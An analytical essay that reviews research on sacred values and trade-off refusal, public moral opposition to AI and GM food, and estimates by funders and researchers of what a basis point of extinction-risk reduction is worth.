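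Another of their experiments, with 63 people, tested whether thinking of exceptions had changed people's minds. Among participants who received this challenge on only half of the items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and went from 46% to 47% on the rest.

When participants in that experiment reconsidered 51 absolute answers, they could think of no exception in 18 cases. In 20 cases, the exception was to protect more of the same good, such as sacrificing some species to save other species, or some lives to save other lives. They named a different kind of benefit only nine times. Someone who would destroy a forest only to save a larger one still won't sell it. Similarly, a person might accept a small extra risk of extinction to remove a bigger one, but refuse to accept it for any other benefit. An interviewer who hears "yes, in some circumstances" therefore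 needs to ask which circumstances the person has in mind.

People change their positions more when someone else supplies the reasons. *Attending to Moral Values* (Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Tetlock questioned people who firmly opposed a market in body organs. He told them that the market would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help to pay for transplants, and that nobody could sell an organ out of financial desperation. Forty per cent changed their minds. It is debatable whether they had given up a sacred value, since the new terms removed much of what they might have objected to.

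People also refuse less often when the harm is smaller or less likely. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people about ten kinds of harm, from racial discrimination to the decay of a museum painting, and varied the chance of harm and the number of times it would occur. People with protected values would allow a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

The form of the question matters as well. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin gave 76 adults specific trade-offs, such as jobs at a factory against species in a river. When they only had to accept or reject the stated terms, or say they were indifferent, they contradicted 17% of their earlier absolute answers. When they had to name an acceptable amount themselves, with a written reminder that they could answer "never", they contradicted 3%. This was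 a small study in an undergraduate journal, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but it suggests that explicitly inviting people to refuse produces more refusals.

It also matters whether people are asked to pay money or accept it. According to Iliev and colleagues, when economists asked how much money would make up for the loss of some natural asset, many people answered that no amount would, because they saw the money as a bribe. Someone who turns down a bribe may not know how much she would spend to protect the same asset, and may not be willing to spend much.

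None of these refusals required participants to give anything up. Berns, Bell and colleagues point out in *The price of your soul* (2012) that researchers usually can't carry out such trades in a laboratory, so participants can take a heroic stand without consequences. Iliev and colleagues tried a measure that is harder to fake, asking people to name the colour in which words appeared on a screen. People who considered abortion an important issue took longer over words such as "fetus" than over neutral words such as "river", presumably because the meaning distracted them. Supporters and opponents of abortion showed the delay equally. But the delay correlated with how important people thought the issue was, and a person can think an issue very important without ruling out every compromise on it.

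### Insensitivity to quantity

If one violation of a sacred value is infinitely bad, then a hundred violations can't be worse. Researchers have had more trouble confirming this prediction than either of the others.

Much of the evidence comes from a problem used in *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999). A dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out two species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open it. Someone who wants to lose as few species as possible should answer 19. Researchers divide the answer by 20 to get a score between zero and one, and treat a low score as a sign that the person is ignoring quantity.

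People with protected values tend to give lower answers, but this is not clear support for the prediction, because the score mixes insensitivity to numbers with omission bias, the preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Someone who would open the dam for up to five extinctions has plainly noticed the numbers, but she counts a species she kills as heavily as four she lets die. Only someone who answers zero treats one extinction as no better than 19. Baron and Ritov (2009) confirmed in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* that omission bias goes with protected values. On a separate question, Ritov and Baron found only a weak tendency to disregard the number of harmful acts.

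Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed how much the result depends on the way the problem is presented. They gave 74 students the dam problem and two others, one about sending food to refugee camps and one about logging. Half of the students received Ritov and Baron's version, which asked them to name a limit. The rest answered five yes-or-no questions, which asked whether they would open the dam if doing so killed two species downstream, then six, 10, 14 and 18.

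Students with more protected values scored lower on sensitivity to quantity in the group that named a limit (a correlation of −.57), but higher in the group that answered five questions (a correlation of .38). Whether these students appeared indifferent or unusually attentive to numbers therefore depended on the question format.

Bartels and Medin suggest that a bare question about opening the dam makes people think about whether they may kill any fish at all. A series of questions with rising numbers, they suggest, implies that some trade is being considered, and then those who care most about fish try hardest to save as many as they can. In a comparison they credit to Daniel Kahneman, a woman may refuse to sell a family heirloom at any price, but once she has decided to sell, her respect for it may lead her to hold out for the best price she can get.

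The reversal may not be reliable. Each group had only about 37 students. Baron objected that a student who says yes to all five questions gets the top score for sensitivity, although she may simply prefer acting to doing nothing and have ignored the numbers. He and Ritov also failed to reproduce the reversal in an internet experiment. Iliev and colleagues, including Bartels and Medin, report this failure and say they don't know why it occurred.

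However, other experiments by members of the same group support the same conclusion. One compared two questions that should get the same answer. When asked whether it is less wrong for a harmful act to happen some number of times than twice as many times, people with protected values took account of quantity in 38% of cases, against 48% for people without them. When asked whether the larger number is worse, the figures were 84% and 74%. Whether protected values seemed to make people less or more sensitive to quantity therefore depended on the wording of the question.

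People's judgments also depend on whether they see one option or two. Bartels (2008) had participants judge officials who either caused some harm to prevent more or let the greater harm happen. In one case, an official approves a vaccine that will kill 480 children because the disease would kill 600. People with protected values were less likely to approve of such decisions when they judged each official separately, but they strongly preferred the decision that saved more lives when they saw the two side by side.

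Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, questioned whether protected values make people prefer inaction. They gave 78 students four environmental problems, such as contaminated drinking water, in which acting and not acting had equally good expected results. Students with many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for students with few. When explaining their choices, students with many protected values were more likely to mention a duty to help, but no more likely to mention a ban on doing harm.

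Tanner and Medin's result contradicts Ritov and Baron's less than it appears to, because the two studies measured different things. Tanner and Medin counted people as holding a protected value if they said an action should go ahead no matter how small its benefits, and it is not very surprising that people who feel bound to act choose to act. Ritov and Baron asked about prohibitions. Someone who thinks nobody may ever gamble with human survival and someone who thinks everybody must do whatever they can to protect it might both be called absolutists, but they could give opposite answers to the dam problem.

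Tanner and Medin also varied the wording, describing the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. Students with few protected values showed the usual framing effect. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 69% chose to act if acting had a certain result, but only 13% if it was a gamble. When they were described as lives lost, the preference reversed. Students with many protected values preferred to act under either description. This resistance to framing is not a reliable sign of a sacred value, because in the experiment on "less wrong" and "worse", the wording affected people with protected values more than others, shifting their answers by 46 percentage points compared with 26.

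Baron and Leshner's experiment on ten kinds of harm offers the clearest comparison between people with and without protected values. As the number of occurrences rose from one to 125, people became less willing to allow the harm. Those with protected values were less willing to begin with, but the number affected their answers about as much as it affected everyone else's.

People are normally not very sensitive to quantity. Iliev and colleagues cite research in which people offered as much to protect a single Ontario lake as to protect every lake in the province. Few of those people can have had an absolute rule about lakes. Some economists thought people who answered this way might be expressing general support for a cause, enjoying the warm glow of giving, or working within a fixed budget. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*,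 ran 11 experiments whose results mostly counted against all three explanations. They concluded that people respond to the type of good and give little weight to the amount. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, makes a similar point about judgments of importance. When asked what clean water is worth, people consider how much clean water matters and give little thought to the number of litres.

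The same thing happens outside public policy. According to *When Is More Better?*, people become insensitive to size when they judge by feeling, when they cannot tell whether an amount is large, and when they see one case at a time. A question about a small probability of human extinction could easily meet all three conditions.

So a study of whether people take account of quantity needs a comparison group. On the "less wrong" question, people with protected values took account of quantity in only 38% of cases, but people without protected values did so in only 48%. Most of the neglect had nothing to do with sacred values. A researcher who had questioned only the first group could not have known this, and might have taken the 38% as strong evidence of absolutism.

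### Telling a sacred value from a very large one

Insensitivity to quantity is the weakest of the three markers because someone who rates a small risk and a large one as equally bad may just be neglecting scale, as most people do. People may also hold an absolute value while responding carefully to the numbers, as the students in Bartels and Medin's second format apparently did. The marker might be useful evidence if a group neglected quantity much more than a similar group did, and kept doing so when the two amounts appeared side by side.

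Refusing a trade is only weak evidence that someone holds a sacred value, since more than half of students' answers about rivers, tuna and lead pipes were absolute. It is stronger evidence against a sacred value if someone thinks about a trade and calmly names the sum she would accept, because she is then not treating the thing as beyond price, at least on that occasion and in that amount.

Outrage best distinguishes a sacred value from a very large finite one, particularly when it grows as the offer improves. People who place a very large but finite value on something may turn down $1 billion a year for a century, but they have no reason to like a deal less because it includes the money. Ginges and colleagues found that adding money increased outrage among people with much at stake, and reduced it among neighbours who also opposed the deals but did not rule out every trade.

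Anger that grows with the amount of money offered may not show that someone holds a sacred value. A football referee who is offered £500 to award a penalty will be angry, and she may be angrier at £5,000, because she objects to the suggestion that she is corrupt, though she doesn't think the match is sacred. People who have staked their careers on a cause may take any offer of money to compromise it as the same suggestion. To separate the two reactions, a researcher would have to make the same people a similar offer over something they take just as seriously but would be willing to trade.

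## Surveys and media studies of moral opposition to AI

Psychologists have asked people who oppose AI whether anything would change their minds, but they surveyed ordinary Americans about such things as AI-generated art. The fullest study is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026). It examines whether people resist AI because they expect it to work badly or because they think it is wrong, using news headlines, surveys, and a task in which using AI would have helped the participants.

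### Headlines, opponents and a grading task

The headlines came from a large collection of American media and ran from 2018 to 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reprints a summary by the team, gives the total as 69,890. The team compared the moral language in headlines about AI with that in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, both of which have met moral opposition for decades. The level for AI was comparable, though higher than for either of the others. Moral language about AI surged after the launch of the image generator DALL-E and, most sharply, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

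Headlines are weak evidence of what anyone holds sacred. A headline about novelists accusing an AI company of theft contains moral language whatever the journalist thinks, and the novelists may be willing to settle for money.

In the surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial, which psychologists call consequence insensitivity. Most also said that the amount of use made no difference, and that the practice would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. If more than half of the opponents of each application were absolute opponents, meaning they answered this way, then absolute opponents made up between 3% and 6% of participants for the least opposed application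 and between 22% and 44% for the most opposed.

Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the study, introduces an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, by stressing that these people are a minority, however loud. The essay is about whether absolute opposition to AI is reasonable, not how common it is.

An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four applications (art, companions and legal tools), but not for chatbots. Someone who rejects AI art whatever its risks and benefits, but weighs those of chatbots, does not have a rule against AI in general.

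Even so, people who objected to one application tended to object to the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used statistical models to test whether one or several underlying attitudes best explained people's answers, and a single attitude fitted best. This is a little surprising, because a person who judged each application on its merits could easily condemn an AI companion that might deepen someone's loneliness but welcome an AI legal tool that might help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. The team concludes that people have a general moral feeling about AI.

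However, the model can't show that the feeling is moral, or that it came before the reasons. Distrust of the companies that sell these products, or unease about new technology in general, would also make the answers correlate. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students whether genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research should be restricted no matter how great their benefits. The three technologies have little in common, but the answers correlated well enough to form one scale. The students who most favoured restrictions tended to be those who felt "creeped out" by things like a stranger's sweaty palms. Royzman and colleagues interpret this as fear of an uncertain threat.

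People who moralized AI mostly gave practical reasons when they explained their opposition in their own words. The summary on Marginal Revolution treats these reasons as rationalizations, suggesting that someone who offers three objections to AI that each fail under mild scrutiny is probably feeling rather than thinking. That may be true of some people, but it is also normal to have several reasons for a view and to keep the view when one of them no longer applies. For example, a man who doesn't smoke because of the cancer risk, the cost and the smell won't start when cigarettes get cheaper.

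The last part of the study measured behaviour with a grading task, given 75 or 573 days after the surveys, in which participants would have benefited from using AI. Each additional standard deviation of moralization in the earlier survey was associated with a 42% drop in AI use. If a person with an average score used AI to grade ten pieces of work, someone one standard deviation higher would have used it for about six.

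These participants gave up a real advantage, which makes their refusals more convincing than survey answers. They may still have doubted that the AI would grade well. The long gap shows that their attitudes lasted, but it doesn't show that those attitudes caused the refusals. Someone who considers AI forbidden would not be expected to use it for six out of ten pieces of grading, although the average could include a few people who refused it altogether.

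### The same question about genetically modified food

Yoel Inbar, one of the psychologists behind the AI study, had earlier looked for the same three signs of absolute opposition in attitudes to genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted Baron and Spranca's question for a survey of 859 Americans. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

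- They did not oppose it.
- It should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing some of it was as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

Scott and colleagues counted people as absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits. They excluded 56 people who agreed with the prohibition but said they did not oppose genetic engineering. Of the rest, 64% were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolutists.

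That makes 46% of the sample, so absolute opposition to genetic engineering was more common in 2013 than opposition of any kind to any AI application in the later study. Yet headlines about AI used at least as much moral language as headlines about genetic engineering. The tone of news coverage seems a poor guide to how many people reject a technology.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents of the food, 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France were insensitive to consequences. These people were more likely than other opponents to disregard quantity, and more willing to campaign against the food.

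The signs of a sacred value therefore appeared together, but they may not be separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier survey, 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three absolute statements. They may have held a consistent moral position, or they may have answered every statement according to whether they liked genetic engineering.

Anger, which is part of the third marker, also did not follow the pattern that sacred-value research predicts. Scott and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. Absolutists were more disgusted than other opponents, averaging 5.48 against 4.42 on a nine-point scale, but anger did not distinguish the two groups once the analysis controlled for disgust. Anger did distinguish them for fishing that kills dolphins, which 72% of participants opposed absolutely. People who find an AI companion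 revolting may likewise differ from people who are furious with a company for risking their lives, even if both groups say their opposition is absolute.

### Whether "never" means never

Critics of this research doubt that the absolutists exist. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) reanalysed the 2013 survey and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support for restrictions on modified food, with a coefficient of .56, compared with .41 among everyone else. Disgust hardly mattered once the analysis included risk and anger. Gray and Schein argue that if absolutists ignored consequences, their views on how dangerous the food is should be unrelated to how strictly they want to regulate it.

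Gray and Schein think people say "never" because they don't believe in the benefits. They compare the question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, and nobody could imagine what the benefits would be. People would give that answer entirely because of the harm to children, even though it sounds as if they are disregarding harm.

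This is a good objection, but the reanalysis doesn't settle it. Scott and colleagues had already argued that people often see a technology as risky because they oppose it, and a correlation can't show whether the opposition or the perceived risk came first. A person might also have a firm rule against something and want stricter laws when it looks more dangerous.

Experiments are more informative here. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five new studies of the statement about prohibition. Most apparent absolutists had misunderstood it or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who still couldn't answer validly, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

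The screening may have excluded the people the study was looking for, because someone who holds a value sacred may for that very reason be unable to take an offer seriously, and so reject the premise. But it is hard to believe that this explains nearly all of the people excluded. Many of the Americans who said that nothing would change their minds about AI companions may simply not have believed that an AI companion could do anyone much good.

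A survey from the University of Wisconsin-Madison offers some support for the critics. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. They found that 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", while 49.5% disagreed. Only 7.1% agreed strongly. Fewer people, 24.2%, agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, so some must have called it wrong without agreeing that it was a moral question.

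Attitudes to research give a further reason to doubt how firmly the 26.5% held their view. Only 19.5% of the sample opposed research that involves AI, so at least a quarter of the people who called the creation of AI wrong whatever its benefits didn't object to such research. Some may have reasoned that scientists might as well use AI now that it exists, but others probably agreed with a strong statement without thinking much about what it ruled out.

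Mild disapproval is also more common than condemnation. In early 2025, Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* found that 36% of 1,000 Americans considered AI more immoral than moral, but only 8% considered it extremely immoral. The largest group, 39%, chose the midpoint.

### Opposition to AI tools and fear of extinction

Even if every absolute answer in the moralization study was sincere, the study would provide little evidence about people committed to preventing extinction, partly because its main question would misclassify them. The question was whether opponents of AI would change their minds if it proved safe and beneficial. Someone who wants to stop AI only because it might kill everyone has no reason to oppose it once it is safe. A campaigner who held human survival sacred, and would refuse any sum of money to accept a 0.01% risk of extinction, could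 therefore honestly answer yes and be classified as someone who weighs consequences.

If a safety researcher said she would oppose AI even if it were harmless, that would suggest she had another objection, perhaps to machines replacing human work. To find out whether she held survival sacred, an interviewer would have to ask her to assume that AI was still dangerous but offered greater benefits.

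The grading task has a similar problem. Many safety researchers work with AI systems every day because they study them. They might score low on moralization and use AI for all of the grading, regardless of what they would accept in exchange for a greater chance of extinction.

Research on persuasion suggests how a practical worry could become a moral one. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments, with 4,756 American participants in total, on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people. The moral arguments also made their attitudes more moralized, which may leave them less willing to compromise, while the non-moral arguments made their attitudes less moralized. If the same holds for extinction risk, a movement that recruits with talk of reckless companies may produce more absolutists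 than one that recruits with probabilities and expected deaths. AI safety has done both, so some parts of the movement could treat extinction risk as a moral absolute and others as a practical concern.

### How much benefits matter

Other studies have compared many uses of AI, which can show whether people become more accepting as the benefits grow. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to judge 12 applications each from a list of 100. Participants first ticked whether each application was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The average ratings ranged from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant to 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

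Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. So people object to some applications for reasons that a simple comparison of risk and benefit leaves out, especially when an organisation is using the AI. Dishonesty and unnaturalness each mattered more than benefit for organisational uses, while benefit mattered most for personal uses. All else being equal, an application that everyone considered beneficial would score 2.7 points higher than one that nobody did.

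Some of this precision probably comes from people trying to be consistent, since they ticked the qualities shortly before giving their verdicts. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

The result for nuclear weapons is the closest to the concern about extinction, but it is hard to interpret. Of the participants who judged it, 94% called it risky and only 8% saw a benefit to anyone. People who see no benefit in something can reject it without holding a sacred value. Eriksson and colleagues also compared different applications, and did not test whether more benefit from the same application would change people's judgments.

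In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2026) surveyed people about automating jobs to separate objections that fade as technology improves from objections that persist however capable it becomes. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, the 2,357 participants accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with AI as it was. When they imagined AI that did the work better and more cheaply than a person, they accepted it in 58%.

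The better offer therefore removed about two-fifths of the refusals, as happens when people are willing to trade their objections for benefits. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) summarises Riley as attributing resistance to doubts about feasibility rather than to ethical objections to devaluing human labour. That seems too strong, given that people still refused automation in 42% of occupations. Some may have objected on principle, while others may have doubted that an AI could do the job better, even though the question told them to imagine that it could.

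### Polls about safety and speed

Polls on AI policy regularly find large majorities in favour of caution. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in August 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* surveyed 1,320 adults that summer and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters three times in 2025 about preemption, under which federal law would override state AI rules, and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. It headlined one set of results "Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin".

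A person can want strict regulation without having considered what would be given up. In the Wisconsin survey, which at least mentioned AI's potential benefits, the public looked less cautious. More people agreed that not creating AI would be irresponsible given those benefits (35.6%) than that creating it was wrong regardless of them (26.5%).

A poll can go further by making people choose between safer AI and faster progress, though a choice of speed is more informative than a choice of safety. People who choose speed are willing to give up some safety for it, unless they expect faster progress to make the world safer, for instance by putting a more careful country in the lead. Those who choose safety may hold it sacred or may just think it is worth the delay. To begin to tell which, a pollster would have to raise the gain from the faster path and ask again.

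Forced-choice questions can also hide a refusal to choose, as Poliquin's comparison of question formats suggests. A respondent who finds it offensive to compare the options may still pick one to get to the next question. So if a poll found that most people would trade some safety for growth, a few of them might object to having to choose.

### Alignment researchers and the pace of AI

In Berg and colleagues' survey of alignment researchers, about a third did not support pausing or slowing AI development. Their answers are more informative than the majority's about whether researchers refuse to trade extinction risk for other benefits. A person who would accept no added risk of extinction for any benefit should want to slow down if that would reduce the risk even slightly. Researchers who didn't support slowing down must have been willing to accept some risk for the sake of progress, doubted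 that a slower pace would make anyone safer, or been unsure. Those who doubted it might have expected less careful developers to catch up, for example, and someone with that expectation could oppose a pause even while holding survival sacred.

The researchers who wanted a slower pace may simply have thought the reduction in risk was worth the delay. It would be more revealing to ask them how small that reduction would have to be for them to change their minds.

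Alignment researchers may also be more willing to compromise than campaigners for a moratorium, so a survey that combined the two groups could produce an average that describes neither.

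## Prices that funders and researchers have put on extinction risk

In November 2021 Linch Zhang, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where donors and researchers discuss how to do the most good. He asked how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Readers who thought survival had no price could have objected to the question. Some commenters criticised the method, but several answered with a number.

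### The answers to Zhang's question

Zhang, who went first, would comfortably fund work that reliably cut the risk by a basis point for $100 million, and he leaned towards paying about $300 million if the grant couldn't wait. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against, though he would pay for more research. He opposed paying far more than $10 billion. He thought a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion would be worth studying, but that the movement shouldn't fund it itself.

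The replies ranged much more widely, mostly because people used different methods.

| How the respondent reached a figure | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|
| Asked what sum it would hurt to take away from good existing work | $25 million |
| Assumed that grants against extinction do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as top health charities | $34 million to $340 million |
| Estimated how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | $154 million |
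| Gut feeling | $1 billion |
| Counted people now alive, at $5,000 a life | $3.5 billion |
| Added future people, discounted by 3% to 5% a year | $70 billion to $333 billion |
| Added future people, discounted by 0.01% a year | $100 trillion |

The last two rows come from one respondent, Nuño Sempere, who used a simple formula. If N people are alive at any time, each year of a person's life is worth X dollars, and each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before, the whole future is worth

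N × X / d

and a basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of that. With ten billion people and $10,000 each, a discount of 3% gives $333 billion. A discount of 0.01% gives $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Another reader objected that the population would hardly stay constant for ever, and that any such sum swings wildly with the discount rate.

None of the respondents condemned another for naming a price. The sharpest remark came from a reader who asked Zhang whether he had ever taken a course in intermediate microeconomics. The respondent who settled on $25 million said he would be "quite sad" to see $100 million spent on a single basis point, but only because he thought the money could buy more safety. He was objecting that Zhang would pay too much, whereas people who hold something sacred are supposed to take offence when someone prices it too low.

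Another reader, apparently without meaning to, tested whether quantity mattered to Zhang by asking if he would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of the reduction. Zhang said yes, but he doubted that anyone could reliably estimate such a small effect, and he said the time spent finding and checking the project might cost more than the project itself. He then suggested a case that might qualify, a cheap measure that cut a one-in-a-million asteroid risk by a tenth.

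Someone who weighs outcomes should answer as Zhang did. But the test was easy, because the reader had pointed out that the two offers were equally cost-effective, and Zhang could hardly have refused the smaller one without looking inconsistent. Bartels and Medin's students also paid closer attention to numbers when the question implied that a trade was already under way. Zhang's answer shows that he can scale a price to a risk when someone sets the two amounts side by side, but he might react differently to a small risk presented on its own.

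### What the prices measure

One respondent wrote that reducing existential risk by a basis point was worth many times the world's annual output, and that in an adequate world all of the movement's efforts would go into reducing that risk. He then priced a basis point at $154 million. He imagined that the movement had $50 billion and guessed that the chance of catastrophe over the next century was 10% if it lost none of the money, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion, and 17% if it lost everything. On those guesses, $2 billion buys 13 basis points, or about $154 million each. Paying more would be a mistake, because the same money could remove more risk elsewhere.

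This price can be much lower than the value of what it buys. Sempere explains the difference in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a later piece for the charity evaluator SoGive. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him because they improved his mood and his work. He would pay that if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. He thinks people have similarly confused the value of preventing extinction with the most that a donor should pay to make extinction slightly less likely.

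The distinction weakens the 2021 answers as evidence against a sacred value. A fund with $1 billion, whose managers care only about human survival, would turn down a project that removes a basis point of extinction risk for $500 million if other projects would do it for $50 million. If asked, the managers would name the most they would spend per basis point, even though they would never accept money to make extinction more likely.

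Most of the lower figures in the table are limits of this kind. They show that the people who named them can compare survival with money without disgust, which counts against the idea that the comparison itself is taboo for them. But this isn't evidence that any of these people would give up some safety for something else.

The $3.5 billion figure is different because it starts from the cost of saving lives by other means. So is a figure from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, who said in an interview that the funder valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. At the time, Zhang couldn't reconcile this with what the funder seemed to be paying. Sempere suggests that the figure was meant for comparison with global health work. A donor may believe that $20 billion is better spent on reducing extinction risk by one basis point than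 on health charities, and still expect to get that reduction for far less. Anyone who compares the two causes has to accept that at some price they would rather buy malaria nets. That trade-off is tragic rather than taboo, because it weighs lives against other lives.

Sempere proposed three thresholds for donors choosing among projects. The most ambitious is the price at which the movement's whole fortune would be just enough to remove all of the risk. He put the fortune at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, which gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point. He thought funders should be eager to support anything that cheap. For the highest threshold, he imagined a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduced the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would definitely not fund anything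 that cost more.

The middle threshold is specific to AI. Sempere guessed that AI safety researchers had together reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. He assumed that there were 300 to 10,000 of them, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that they had worked for an average of three to seven years. This gave him a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. The mean was about $94 billion, presumably because his model allows for cases in which the researchers achieved almost nothing. SoGive added a note doubting all four inputs, and Sempere wasn't sure that the field had done more good than harm, since it may have drawn attention to how powerful AI could become.

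These estimates are too rough to establish what a basis point of risk reduction costs. They are also not fully independent, because Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's estimates when he drew up his own list of prices for the movement. Zhang had described his estimates as off-the-cuff and worried in 2022 that people would rely on them too heavily. But the uncertainty is about facts, such as how much a researcher achieves, and people who hold a value sacred normally don't get as far as arguing about such facts.

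### What a government should pay

Governments would have to take the money from pensions, roads or taxpayers, so a limit on their spending is better evidence of what survival is worth in ordinary goods. Shulman and Thornley recommend a $400 billion programme for the United States. They cautiously assume that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which comes to $40 billion per basis point, and they value each basis point at $64.6 billion. Both figures are far above the most Zhang would have paid, although Zhang was pricing existential risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley count any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

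Shulman and Thornley would spend little of the money on AI, allowing up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go to preparing for pandemics, including a national system for spotting new pathogens in waterways and sewage. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1, in which case the benefits would be over five times the costs. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth paying for even if nobody cared about future generations.

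These are all reasons to spend more, which someone who held survival sacred would also want. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to cost-benefit analysis even in private. They think longtermists shouldn't lobby a government for more once it has funded everything that passes the test. Longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to care about the distant future, and the government should then spend what those citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

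One of their reasons is tactical. Voters who suspect longtermists of wanting to sacrifice the present to the future will shut them out, which will leave everyone worse off. The other is that longtermists have a moral duty to respect what other people want. It is hard to see how anyone who always puts survival first could accept the second reason.

Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to achieve almost as much as a policy that put the long-term future first, because they think each further safety measure reduces risk by less. In their example, a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the risk by half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the other chance lowers it by only a quarter of a point, because less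 risk remains.

### Buying safety and selling it

Zhang asked people what they would give to make the world safer, but not what they would accept to make it more dangerous. Their answers don't show that they would take money to increase the risk, just as a tenant who pays £20 for a smoke alarm hasn't agreed to let her neighbour store petrol in the hallway for £20, or even £2,000.

A donor can consistently put very different prices on removing and accepting the same extinction risk. They might pay at most $100 million to remove a basis point of risk, because the same reduction can be bought elsewhere for that much, and demand over $5.6 trillion to accept one, because that is the expected loss at $7 million a life. The second price is 56,000 times the first, but both are finite.

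Who gets the money also matters. Suppose a fund can reduce extinction risk at a cost of $100 million per basis point, and a company wants to run an experiment that would raise the risk by one basis point.

| The deal | Risk added | Risk removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund spends $1 billion of its own on safety | 0 | 10 basis points | 10 lower |
| The company runs the experiment and gives the fund $1 billion | 1 basis point | 10 basis points | 9 lower |
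| The company runs the experiment and keeps a profit of $1 billion | 1 basis point | 0 | 1 higher |

Someone who cared only about survival should accept the second deal, even if they found it distasteful, because it makes everybody safer. If committed people refused it even when they trusted the figures, they would be following a rule about what they may take part in, as people with protected values often do. The third deal tests whether they would trade survival for ordinary goods. A person with a finite exchange rate would accept it if the profit, or the experiment's other benefits to the world, were large enough.

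There is a little evidence about how much risk people would accept in exchange for advanced AI. In late December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely doom would have to be before it became unacceptable to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can. The median answer was 1%. Taken literally, this means the median respondent would accept a risk just below that, or nearly 100 basis points. If doom means extinction, that is close to 80 million expected deaths.

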